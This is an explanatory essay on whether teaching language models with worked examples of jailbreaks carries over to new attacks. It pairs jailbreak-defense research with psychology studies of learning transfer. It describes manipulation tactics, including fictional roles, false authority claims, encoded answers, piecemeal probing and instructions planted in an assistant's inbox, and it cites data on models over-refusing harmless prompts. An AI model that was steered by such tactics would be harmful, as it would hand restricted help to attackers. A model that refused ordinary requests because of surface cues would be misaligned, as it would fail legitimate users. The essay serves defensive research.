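# Near and Far Transfer When Language Models Are Taught to Recognize Manipulation by Example

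## Jailbreaks, demonstrations and the transfer of learning

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation written to make a language model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. The writer may present the request as fiction, claim a professional need for the answer, or put the request in a form that the safety training never covered. One defense is to teach the model with examples of manipulative prompts and the right responses, sometimes adding an explanation of the tactics each prompt uses. Attackers keep writing new prompts, so the value of this teaching depends on what psychologists call transfer, which means applying a lesson to cases other than the ones that taught it.

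### How a chat model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a large language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At that stage, the model will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. The developer then turns it into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

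The simplest safety method is refusal training, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with short refusals and no reasoning. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a typical version. They mixed 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers with 1,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a safe refusal written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Training raised the probability of each token in the target answer, given the prompt and the preceding tokens, by minimizing the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. The objective is the same for refusals as for other answers, so the model learns to imitate refusals just as it learns to imitate recipes or summaries.

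The recipe works quite well on plain requests. The two larger models that Lu and colleagues trained, with seven and eight billion weights, refused more than 90% of harmful test prompts. They also began to refuse harmless prompts that look harmful, at rates above 20%. A programmer's question about how to kill a Python process is the kind of prompt they might refuse. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace this over-refusal to cues in the wording of the training prompts. The model learns to refuse prompts that contain those cues, even though some of the cues are harmless.

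*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. The company had trained its earlier o1 and o3 models to reason about a written safety policy before answering, but they still had to either comply or refuse. For GPT-5, it changed the reward used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens answers that score well. Each answer received a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward was their product. A clearly unsafe answer therefore earned nothing, however helpful it was, while a partial answer within the policy could earn more than a flat refusal.

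### What counts as a successful jailbreak

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave an early formal definition of a jailbreak attack. The attacker modifies a prompt P that the model should refuse and submits the new version, P′, to try to get an on-topic answer to P. They sorted the outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers, and unclear cases in which the model misread the prompt or drifted to another subject. They did not grade the answers for accuracy.

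Developers now consider how much a jailbreak helps an attacker as well as whether the model answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines jailbreaks in a 2026 post on Claude Fable 5 as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Those safeguards include the model's own safety training and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. Teaching a model by example strengthens only the safety training. The post proposes a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. A technique that takes an attacker no further than existing tools scores 0, and scores are higher for techniques that work on more tasks and are easier to find and use. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the top of the scale.

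Research papers mostly use a cruder measure, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack attempts that get a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge that scores each attempt as a function that takes the original request and the model's response and returns 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failed one. The ASR is the average of these scores. People can do the judging, but a test may produce thousands of responses, so researchers usually ask another model whether each response complied with the harmful request.

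The choice of judge can greatly change the measured ASR. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. One was a classifier that the makers of the HarmBench test set had trained for this task. The other three were small general chat models with a short grading prompt. People labeled about 45% of the responses harmful. The error rates Gao reports imply that the classifier labeled about 53% harmful, and the chat models 36%, 8% and 3%. Larger chat models with better prompts may well do better, but Gao tested neither.

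A second result in the same paper matters more for work on refusals. When Gao added a one-sentence refusal before a harmful response and left the rest unchanged, the chat models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, while the classifier reversed 0.4%. A defense that only taught a model to open with an apology could look far better than it is if one of these chat models scored it.

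Dedicated classifiers can also be unreliable. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels and found that four published judges, including the HarmBench classifier, did little better than chance. In Gao's test, the same classifier agreed with people 90% of the time. Much of the gap probably arises because Schwinn and colleagues sent people only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to score, so their figure describes performance on the hard cases rather than on a whole test run.

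Even with a perfect judge, two success rates may measure different things. Some studies give an attack one try per request, while others count a success if any of several tries gets through. If each try has an independent one-in-ten chance, ten tries succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons are unsound for reasons like this. The safest evidence comes from a single study in which the same judge scores the same attacks before and after the teaching.

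### Two places to put an example

An in-context demonstration is an example that a developer puts in the model's prompt. It changes the model's behavior without changing its weights, and only while it remains in the prompt. Attackers use the same mechanism. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, describe attacks that fill the prompt with examples of unsafe answers so that the model continues the pattern. A defender who puts examples of well-handled manipulation in the prompt relies on the same tendency.

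The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the examples. The lesson is then stored in the weights, so it takes up no space in the prompt and applies to every user. But fine-tuning requires a training run and access to the weights, and it can change how the model responds to unrelated prompts, as the over-refusal in Lu and colleagues' models showed. A demonstration in the prompt is easier to correct, because the developer can delete it.

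The same example can go in either place. Its content is a separate choice, and so is the range of cases used to test whether the model learned from it.

### Near and far transfer

Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, illustrate near transfer with a garage mechanic who repairs the engine of a new car model. The engine looks much like earlier ones, so the mechanic can apply a practiced routine mostly automatically. If the same mechanic then had to find the fault in a central heating system, little of that routine would apply, but a more general habit, such as testing one part of a system at a time, might still help. That would be far transfer, which is applying a lesson to a case that looks remote from the one where it was learned.

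Perkins and Salomon warn that near and far "resist precise codification". They mention puzzles that have the same rules but different stories. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves rings of different sizes among pegs. In another version, monsters pass crystal globes to one another under logically equivalent rules. The two puzzles look almost nothing alike, so it is hard to say whether transfer from one to the other is near or far. Jailbreaks raise the same difficulty, so measuring the distance requires a finer scale of five steps, ranging from the same attack with a new request to an entirely new setting.

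Tests on far cases can reveal differences in learning that tests on near cases miss. *Learning and Transfer* (2000), a chapter from the US National Research Council, describes an old experiment in which two groups of children practiced throwing darts at a target under 12 inches of water. One group also heard an explanation of refraction, the bending of light that makes the target appear to be somewhere it is not. At 12 inches the groups did equally well. When the experimenters moved the target to a depth of 4 inches, the children who had heard the explanation did much better.

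The dart-throwing experiment with children is not evidence about language models, but it shows how a test of a jailbreak defense can go wrong. If researchers teach a model with examples from one family of attacks and test it on the same family, it may score the same whether the examples contained bare refusals or careful explanations, even when it learned different things from them.

### One manipulation, with and without its explanation

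In education, a worked example is a problem shown with the steps of its solution. Researchers have long studied when such examples teach more than how to solve the problem shown. For jailbreaks, a worked example is a manipulative prompt shown with the right response and an attack decomposition, which is an explanation of the prompt's moves and the request they hide. The table outlines one case beside the same prompt as refusal training would present it.

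| Part of the example | With a bare refusal | As a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A message asks the model to speak as an expert character in a story, says that the writer's official position permits access to the answer, and has the character explain a dangerous procedure. | The same message. |
| First move | Absent | Fictional role. The character would be speaking, but the instructions would work just as well outside the story. |
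| Second move | Absent | Claim of authority. The model cannot check the claim. |
| Hidden request | Absent | Usable instructions for causing serious harm. |
| Response | One sentence of refusal. | The model declines to give the instructions, says why, and offers to write the scene without the technical detail. |

A model could learn many different rules from the bare refusal, such as refusing this topic, stories with experts in them, or anyone who mentions an official position. Several of those rules would stop this attack, but most are bad because they would also block legitimate requests, such as those from a novelist whose hero is a chemist or a real official with a routine question. The worked example narrows the choice by identifying the instructions as the source of harm, rather than the story or the claim of authority. The model should therefore answer a harmless request that comes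 with the same story and claim, and refuse the harmful request even when it is presented differently.

Published training sets apply this idea to different degrees. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) rewrites each bare refusal as a summary of what the user wants, a statement of which harm categories the request falls under and why, and then the refusal. This states the hidden request but doesn't name the manipulations used to hide it. Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, name the manipulations as well. They studied thirteen jailbreak techniques and listed twenty-one basic manipulations, such as replacing words or translating the text. Each of their training examples contains a prompt, a chain of reasoning and a safe response. The reasoning first covers how the whole message is framed, then checks the suspicious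 parts against the list, and finally compares the apparent purpose with the real one.

The word "decomposition" also has an almost opposite use in this field. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a decomposition attack as one that splits a harmful goal into pieces, each of which would pass a filter on its own. The attacker does this to hide the purpose of a task, whereas a defender uses an attack decomposition to expose the purpose of a prompt. In the benchmark of *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), harmful tasks are split into six harmless-looking subtasks on average.

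There is some evidence that adding reasons to refusal training helps. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned three models on the same prompts in two ways, by plain imitation and with reasoning about whether the request was safe before the decision. The reasoning justified the decision and was not built around an attacker's tactics, so the study tests explanation in general. On StrongREJECT, a set of plain and disguised harmful requests, the reasoning cut the attack success rate from 34.3% to 6.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 31.0% to 7.9% in Gemma-2-9B. Qwen3-8B had little room to improve and went from 7.4% to 4.3%, a difference within the margin of error. All three models also refused fewer harmless prompts. In Gemma the share fell from 36.0% to 0.8%, roughly as expected if the reasons had steered the model away from the bad rules.

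With the same explanations, the gain nearly vanished on WildJailbreak, a different set of 2,000 adversarial prompts. The attack success rate fell from 47.8% to 45.3% in Llama and from 44.2% to 38.6% in Gemma, but rose from 35.3% to 36.6% in Qwen.

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) reports a similar limit for refusal training, which fails to generalize to attacks unlike those in its training data. A model trained on the example in the table may well decline the same message with a different dangerous procedure. It may also decline when a film script replaces the story. The harder case is a manipulation that seeks the same kind of harmful instructions without a character or a claim of authority, using techniques never named in the model's training. Which lessons, if any, transfer to that case?

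## How far a new manipulation lies from the taught ones

Whether a model recognizes a new manipulation depends on how much that manipulation differs from the taught ones, and two manipulations can differ in several ways at once. Psychologists met the same difficulty with human learners. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that a century of debate over whether far transfer happens at all had been inconclusive because researchers rarely specified how their tests differed from their lessons, and so ended up comparing "apples and oranges".

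### Nine dimensions of transfer

Barnett and Ceci proposed nine dimensions for describing a transfer experiment. Three concern content, meaning what the learner carries over, and six concern context, meaning when and where the learner has to use it. Most of the nine have some counterpart for a language model.

| Dimension | For a person | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle | A habit of refusing one kind of prompt, or a rule about finding the request a prompt hides |
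| Performance change | Greater speed, greater accuracy or a better approach | Fewer harmful answers, or better reasoning before the answer |
| Memory demands | Whether the learner must recall the lesson and see that it applies, or only carry it out | Whether the example is in the prompt or only in the weights, and whether a cue points to it |
| Knowledge domain | The subject | The topic of the request |
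| Physical context | The place | None |
| Temporal context | The time since the lesson | None while the weights stay fixed |
| Functional context | The purpose, such as schoolwork or play | The job, such as chatting or operating software |
| Social context | Working alone or with others | Partial: one user, or several users and other AI systems |
| Modality | Reading, listening or doing | Text, images or speech |

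Transfer tasks differ in their memory demands. *Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, describes three stages of transfer, in which a student recognizes that earlier knowledge is relevant, recalls it accurately and then applies it. If an exam question supplies the formula, the student doesn't have to recall it, and if the question also says to use the formula, the student doesn't have to recognize that it is relevant. Similarly, a model given an in-context demonstration doesn't have to recall the example, but it still has to treat the example as relevant to the message that follows.

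Time is the clearest mismatch between people and models. People forget, but a model with fixed weights responds to the same prompt the same way a year later, apart from randomness in token sampling. Further fine-tuning can damage what the model learned, though the damage comes from the new training, not the delay. Attackers may invent new manipulations during that year, but that is better recorded as a change in the attacks.

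Barnett and Ceci concluded that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. An effect size is a standardized measure of how much difference a lesson made. One experiment could change the subject but test students in the same classroom an hour later, while another could keep the subject but test them at work after five years. Both could count as far transfer, but their average would describe neither. Even if each of the nine dimensions could only be near or far, there would be 512 combinations, and researchers have tried only some of them. Barnett and Ceci found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but the critical conditions for many key questions remained untested.

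Their taxonomy has not settled what "context" means. LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, complain that researchers still define the term inconsistently. Memory researchers often use it for the physical surroundings, such as being underwater or on land, while educational researchers frequently use it for how similar the materials or mental operations are.

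The taxonomy also has no dimension for how a manipulation is built, which matters a great deal for jailbreaks. Two prompts can match on all six context dimensions and still work by quite different means. A scale for jailbreaks has to weight that difference heavily.

### Five steps of distance

Imagine a museum with a puzzle trail and a chat assistant that may give hints but must not reveal answers. The developer teaches the assistant with two worked examples. In the first, a visitor asks it to play a wizard who knows every answer, claims to work at the museum, and asks for the solution to puzzle 3. In the second, a visitor asks for a solution spelled backwards. New attempts can then lie at five distances from these lessons:

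1. Same attack with a new request. The message about the wizard and the museum job comes back word for word, except that it asks about puzzle 7.
2. Variant of the attack. The wizard is now a pirate, and the visitor claims to be a volunteer guide.
3. New combination of known moves. The visitor asks the wizard to spell the solution backwards.
4. New move. The visitor never asks for the solution, but works it out through yes-or-no questions about its letters.
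5. New setting. The assistant now handles the museum's email, and a message in the inbox tells it to include the solutions in its next reply.

An assistant that had only memorized the wizard message could pass the first step. To pass the second, it must ignore changed surface details. The third combines familiar parts in a new structure, so it helps to have learned the parts separately. At the fourth, knowing about wizards and job claims is useless, but the general principle that the solution must not get out by any route could still help. This fits Barnett and Ceci's view of transfer, which *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* summarizes. They expected transfer most where a learner applies a deep general principle to a specific task, where the old and new tasks have similar requirements, and where the new task demands little of memory.

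The steps are a rough ordering, and the gaps between them need not be equal. The boundaries between steps also depend on how finely someone divides the moves. If a list has a single entry covering all kinds of pretense, a pirate and an imaginary legal system fall under the same move, and the second is a variant of the first. In a longer list, the second might be a new move. The list of twenty-one basic manipulations by Pu and colleagues is one reasonable choice among many.

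The fifth step, a change of setting, also differs from the other four because it can accompany any of them. The wizard message might arrive unchanged in the assistant's inbox, and an assistant might handle that more easily than a new move in an ordinary chat. A careful description of a test therefore gives both the setting and how new the attack is.

### What "out-of-distribution" means in different papers

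Machine learning researchers usually describe far cases as out-of-distribution, meaning that the test examples come from a different source than the training examples. The term doesn't indicate how different the source is. In the Rapid Response benchmark, it refers to unseen variants of known attacks, which are at step two. The test of Pu and colleagues' defense includes attacks that appeared later than the ones in training, which may be at step two, three or four. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, the training prompts are plain harmful requests, so any jailbreak counts as out-of-distribution, including the oldest and simplest.

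Papers that use a separate test set without claiming much distance also vary in how far the test prompts lie from the training ones. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, each paired with a jailbroken version, and testing on 100 different requests in the same format. Most of these test prompts are at step one, but some may be at step two because the jailbroken versions came from PAIR, a method in which one model writes and revises the disguise for each request.

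For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers gathered 9,938 adversarial prompts, 4,571 of which worked on Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the model so that its internal activity on the successful prompts came to resemble its activity on the unsuccessful ones. Compliance fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. But they had split the prompts into training and test sets at random, which in a large collection puts very similar prompts in both sets. The result is therefore good evidence of near transfer but little evidence of how the model would handle a manipulation missing from the collection.

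Results that pool seen and unseen attacks are harder to interpret. The evaluation in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) mixes seen and unseen jailbreaks to test generalization. Suppose half the attacks in such a mix were seen in training and every attack starts with a 40% success rate. The pooled rate would fall to 20% if training stopped every seen attack and had no effect on the rest, or if it halved the success rate of every attack. Distinguishing these cases requires separate success rates for seen and unseen attacks.

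An attack that never appeared in the fine-tuning examples may still not be new to the model, because it may have been described earlier in the pretraining data or included in the developer's own safety training. *The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for public benchmarks in general. Even comparing the model before and after fine-tuning can't show whether it generalized from the examples to a new case or whether the examples prompted it to use something it had already learned. Attacks invented after the model's training data ends are a better test, though they may still reuse older techniques.

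### A ceiling on the error

Statisticians have formalized the idea that a learned rule becomes less accurate as new cases differ more from the training examples. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) considered a spam filter trained on one group's email, then used by someone new. The filter should help if people broadly agree on what spam is, but each person receives a different mix of messages. For jailbreaks, the old email corresponds to prompts like the taught ones, the new user's email to the new prompts, and the filter to whatever rule the model has learned for refusing or answering.

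Leaving out a correction for limited samples, their main bound is:

error on new cases ≤ error on cases like the training ones + divergence + λ

Each error is the share of cases that the learned rule gets wrong. Any two rules that the learner could have adopted may disagree at different rates on the old and new cases. The divergence is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules. (It is half of the HΔH-divergence in the original notation.) The constant λ is the lowest sum of error rates on the old and new cases that any one of these rules achieves.

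The proof starts from the fact that the learned rule can be wrong on a new case only if the best joint rule is wrong or the two rules disagree. By the definition of divergence, their rate of disagreement on the new cases is at most their rate on the old cases plus the divergence. On the old cases, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The learned rule's error on the new cases is therefore at most the sum of its error on the old cases, the divergence, and λ, which is the joint rule's error on the old cases plus its error on the new ones.

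The divergence captures the problem with bare refusals. Consider two rules a model might have learned, "refuse when a fictional character is to speak" and "refuse when the message seeks harmful instructions". If nearly all the harmful training prompts used a character and the harmless ones did not, the rules might disagree on only 2% of the training cases. On new cases without characters, they might disagree on 60%, which would make the divergence at least 58 percentage points. With an error of 3% on the old cases and a λ of 2%, the upper bound on the error for new cases is at least 63%. A model that had learned the second rule might do far better than that, but the bound must also cover a model that had learned the first, because the training cases barely distinguished the two.

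A large λ means that no available rule does well on both the old and new cases, so training on the old cases alone gives no reason to expect success on the new ones. This could happen if the right answer changed between the two sets. For example, a question about opening a lock might deserve a refusal from a children's tutor and a full answer from a locksmith's assistant.

Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate a simpler version of the divergence without knowing the right verdicts. Their method labels every old case 0 and every new case 1, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. The estimate ranges from zero, when the best classifier in the chosen class can only guess, to its maximum, when that classifier separates the cases perfectly. A developer could do this with two collections of jailbreaks before testing any defense on them.

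For a large language model, the bound is more useful as a way of thinking than as a number. The model can represent so many rules that some pair will probably agree on the old cases and disagree on most of the new ones, which pushes the upper limit on the error rate toward 100% or past it. The bound also applies only to the average error over a fixed set of new cases, while an attacker can search for the cases the model is most likely to get wrong.

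### Distance inside the model

A more direct approach is to measure how far apart two prompts are inside the model. A model produces long lists of numbers as it processes a prompt, and researchers can condense these into one list, called an embedding, that serves as the prompt's coordinates. Prompts that the model processes similarly tend to have embeddings close together. Wang and colleagues defined a test prompt's distance as the straight-line distance from its embedding to the nearest training prompt's embedding.

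The team took its prompts from the harmful part of WildJailbreak. In the seminar talk *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, Wang (2026) describes choosing 47 training prompts that had many close neighbors among more than 80,000 examples. The test set held 2,999 other prompts, chosen to cover a wide range of distances. The team fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with seven or eight billion weights by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Each model answered each test prompt ten times, and a larger model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

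Wang and colleagues then compared several ways refusal might vary with distance, including a flat line, which would mean that distance made no difference. In all three models the evidence overwhelmingly favored a curve that changes with distance, and the researchers concluded that the training had generalized only locally. The models refused at most one in thirty harmless requests, so they had not simply started refusing everything. Their scores on a general knowledge test changed by no more than two percentage points.

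This is the most direct support so far for the prediction that protection falls as attacks get farther from the examples, the first of six suggested by this comparison of human and machine learning. But the curves show the refusal rate after training, not how much it rose, so some of the slope may reflect differences in how often the models refused those prompts before training. All the prompts also came from one dataset, and one model did all the judging.

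Embedding distance also mixes a prompt's surface features with the structure of its manipulation. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues applied thirteen rewritings that keep a prompt's intent but change its form, such as turning it into a direct question. A simple formula, which rescales the original embedding and adds a fixed shift, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the rewritten embeddings. Changing only the format can therefore move a prompt a measurable distance. By this measure, the old wizard message with a new topic might be far from the taught examples, while a new move on a familiar topic might be near them. The five steps separate those cases, although someone has to assign each attack to a step by hand.

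Wang and colleagues use a toy model in which five attacks sit at equal intervals around a circle of circumference 1. A tester tries them in order, one per round, and the trainer adds each to the training data along with one altered copy of a known prompt, shifted by a third of the circle. Every training prompt protects the points within a certain range of it. If that range is below 1/15, the altered copies are too far from the remaining attacks to protect against them, and all five attacks succeed before the trainer adds them. With a range of 0.08, just above 1/15, only three succeed. Real prompts do not lie on a circle, but the example shows how a small increase in range can make the same training examples protect against more attacks.

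### The transfer ratio

Published studies seldom report embedding distances, but many report attack success rates on nearer and farther attacks. The transfer ratio is a simple way to compare these. It is the relative fall in ASR on far attacks divided by the relative fall on near ones:

transfer ratio = [(far ASR before − far ASR after) / far ASR before] ÷ [(near ASR before − near ASR after) / near ASR before]

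A ratio of 1 means the lesson reduced the success rates of far and near attacks by the same proportion. A ratio of 0 means it had no effect on far attacks, and a negative ratio means it made them more successful. The table shows the calculation for three hypothetical defenses.

| Invented defense | Near ASR | Far ASR | Near fall | Far fall | Transfer ratio | Far ASR after ÷ near ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
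| A | 50% to 40% | 50% to 40% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 50% to 10% | 50% to 30% | 80% | 40% | 0.50 | 3 |
| C | 50% to 0.5% | 50% to 5% | 99% | 90% | 0.91 | 10 |

Defense A has a perfect ratio but is the worst of the three, because it barely protects against either near or far attacks. Defense C is clearly the best. Even so, far attacks succeed against it ten times as often as near ones, producing 5,000 harmful answers in 100,000 attempts instead of 500, although its ratio of 0.91 makes near and far protection look almost equal.

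The transfer ratio hides a larger relative difference between near and far success rates as the near defense improves. Suppose near and far attacks start with the same success rate and the transfer ratio is 0.9. If the lesson halves the success rate of near attacks, far attacks succeed 1.1 times as often as near ones. If it stops 99% of the near attacks that used to succeed, far attacks succeed about 11 times as often as near ones, and at 99.9%, about 100 times as often. Small tests can't measure these low near rates well. With one attempt at each of 100 prompts, the lowest measurable rate above zero is 1%, so a true near rate of 0.5% would probably show up as either 0% or 1%.

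The ratio is still useful for identifying training that hardly transfers. The reasoning that Nguyen and colleagues added cut their Llama model's attack success rate by about 80% on StrongREJECT but only about 5% on WildJailbreak. If StrongREJECT counts as the nearer set, dividing the second reduction by the first gives a ratio below 0.1. When the ratio is high, the final attack success rates matter more.

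## Why people fail to use a solution they have learned

A learner can remember a lesson well and still fail to apply it to a new case. Psychologists have studied this failure for decades with a medical puzzle that Karl Duncker devised. A patient has a stomach tumor that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor.

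Few people think of this without help. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story to read first. In it, a general wants to capture a fortress at the center of a country. Mines on the roads would explode under a whole army but not under small groups, so the general sends small groups down different roads to reach the fortress at the same time. The story contains the solution to the tumor puzzle, with soldiers in place of rays.

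### Four steps from an example to an answer

Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, divide problem solving by analogy into four steps, which can overlap. The solver forms a mental picture of both problems, selects the old one as relevant, matches its parts to the parts of the new one, and extends the match into a solution. Novick and Holyoak (1991) also treat matching and adapting as separate steps, since someone can see which parts correspond and still not know what to do. With the fortress story, the steps look like this:

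1. Storing. The solver has to remember how the general won. Someone who remembers only that a clever general took a fortress has nothing to apply.
2. Noticing. The tumor puzzle has to bring the story to mind, although it mentions no soldiers, roads or mines.
3. Mapping. The fortress corresponds to the tumor, the army to the rays, and the roads to the paths through the body.
4. Adapting. An army splits easily into groups, but a single ray doesn't, so the solver may have to bring in several machines.

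How well the story maps onto the puzzle depends on how much detail the description includes. The details don't match exactly, because the mines threaten the army in the story while the rays threaten the tissue in the puzzle. The two do match in a broader description, in which the full force cannot travel along a single path. But a description can also be too broad. One student who had read a version of the story concluded only that the general had found new information, so perhaps the doctor might too.

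An attack decomposition could also teach a lesson that is too narrow or too broad. For the museum assistant that must not reveal puzzle solutions, "watch out for wizards" would be too narrow, and "visitors may be dishonest" would be too broad to help with any particular message.

Novick and Holyoak add learning as a final part of the process. Solving one problem by analogy with another may give the solver a schema, an abstract description of the class of problems, which should make the next problem of that kind easier.

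### Remembering the story without using it

Gick and Holyoak first checked that people could use the story. All ten students who read it and were told to treat it as a hint proposed the converging rays, while none of the ten who read no story did. An experimenter had been prompting these students as they thought aloud, so the next experiment used printed booklets. In that experiment, 76% of the students with the story gave a full or partial version of the solution, compared with 8% of those without it.

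A later experiment left out the instruction for some students. All of them memorized three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, supposedly for a test of recall, and then received the tumor puzzle. Eleven of the twelve students who were told that one of the stories might help found the solution, compared with three of the fifteen who got no hint. The two groups had recalled nearly the same amount of the fortress story, about 32 and 34 of its 43 pieces of information. The students without the hint remembered the solution, but most did not see that it applied.

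Leaving out the other two stories helped somewhat. Of 37 students who read only the fortress story, 43% solved the puzzle before getting a hint, and 76% had solved it by the end. The hint helped only students who had read the fortress story. It produced no new solutions among ten students who had read an unrelated one.

Holyoak and Koh summarize the typical result of these experiments: about 10% of people solve the puzzle without the story, 30% solve it after reading the story, and 75% solve it after a hint to use the story. The story could therefore help about 65 people in every 100, but only about 20 benefited without a hint. The other 45, or roughly 70% of those it could have helped, did not notice that it was relevant.

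Stories can also mislead. In one version, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten students who read it suggested operating on the patient or pushing a tube through the stomach wall, even though the puzzle rules out an operation, compared with five of the ten students who read no story. Even the helpful story narrowed people's thinking. In the booklet experiment, its readers proposed an average of 1.2 other solutions, compared with 2.1 for students who had read nothing. A model taught with examples of manipulation could similarly mistake a harmless message for manipulation because it resembles one of the examples.

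### Shared elements and shared structure

The psychologist Edward Thorndike explained poor transfer by arguing that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements, such as facts or procedures. Bransford and Schwartz's *Rethinking Transfer* describes a 1901 experiment in which Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles. The training did little to improve their estimates for circles and triangles. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that the mind is "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations".

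On this account, the fortress story should be almost no help, because an army and a ray share almost no concrete features. But the story does help after a hint, which Thorndike's theory has trouble explaining unless "weak forces that meet at a target" counts as a shared element. If elements can be that abstract, the theory needs a way to determine which ones matter.

Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory describes how people draw analogies. It distinguishes the attributes of a single object, such as being round, from relations between objects, such as one surrounding another. An analogy pairs each object in the old case with one in the new case so that the same relations hold in both, even if the objects themselves have little in common. Some relations also connect other relations, as when one event causes another. People prefer to match whole systems of connected relations over isolated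 similarities, a preference Gentner calls systematicity.

*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) illustrates the main kinds of similarity by comparing things to water. Milk is like water in both its attributes and its relations. Heat is like water only in its relations, since both flow. A gleaming glass tabletop is like water only in its appearance. For the museum assistant, a pirate's claim to be a volunteer guide has the same structure as the wizard's claim to work there, while a child's harmless story about a wizard resembles the wizard's claim only on the surface.

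People tend to recall earlier examples by surface similarity rather than structure. Gentner and colleagues had people read a large set of stories and later write down any that a new set brought to mind. The readers mostly remembered stories that were similar on the surface, but they relied on structure when rating how well conclusions from one story would carry over to another. In a further test, they could pick out the structural match from a set of candidates, so they had not simply failed to store it.

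Expertise appears to help people more with judging whether a remembered problem matches a new one than with recalling a good match. Gentner and colleagues cite a study by Laura Novick in which expert mathematicians, like novices, often thought first of problems with a misleading surface resemblance to the new one, but the experts were quicker to reject them.

Holyoak and Koh separated the effects of surface and structure in one experiment. They wrote four stories in which several weak beams, aimed from different directions, repair the filament of a sealed lightbulb. The beams were either lasers, which resemble the rays in the tumor puzzle, or ultrasound, which resembles them less. The reason for using weak beams also varied. In two stories, a strong beam would break the glass, as strong rays would harm the tissue. In the other two, no machine could produce a strong beam, which made the different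 directions less essential to the solution. Each group had 15 or 16 people.

| Lightbulb story | Solved the tumor puzzle before a hint | Solved it in total |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, no strong machine | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, no strong machine | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, the surface and structural changes lowered the solution rate by about the same amount. After the hint, the surface change made almost no difference, with 68% of people in the laser groups and 64% in the ultrasound groups reaching the solution. The structural change still mattered, with 78% reaching it after the fragile-glass stories and 54% after the others. The hint helped people notice the story, but a weaker analogy was still harder to apply.

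When two problems match in both surface and structure, people can transfer a solution without a hint, even after a delay. Holyoak and Koh also tested 21 students who had studied the tumor puzzle in a psychology course three to seven days earlier. They gave the students the lightbulb problem without its solution and did not mention the course, and 81% solved it. Only one of ten students from classes that used other textbooks did.

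### What comparison adds

Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tried to get people to notice the analogy without a hint. In their first experiment, some students read the fortress story and a second story in which a fire chief has a circle of people throw buckets of water on a blaze at the same time. Half of them also described how the stories were alike. Before getting a hint, 47% of those who compared the stories solved the tumor puzzle, against 16% of those who only read and summarized them.

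With 19 students in each group, that is nine people compared with three. After a hint, the totals were 68% and 74%, so comparison had helped more people notice that they could use the solution but had not made more people able to use it.

This advantage disappeared in the second experiment, in which students spent about half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before the puzzle. They believed they were taking part in several separate studies. Between 6% and 11% of each group solved the puzzle before a hint, about the rate expected with no story. After a hint, the total who had solved it rose to 65% for students tested that day and 42% for those tested a week later, so many still remembered the solution. Without a hint, students tested after a week did hardly worse than those tested after half an hour, so Catrambone and Holyoak attribute the failure mainly to the change of context.

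The students who did not compare the stories summarized them a second time instead, so that both groups did a similar amount of work. This was a sensible way to test whether comparison had helped in the first experiment only by making people think harder. But almost nobody in either group solved the puzzle, so the experiment could not answer that question.

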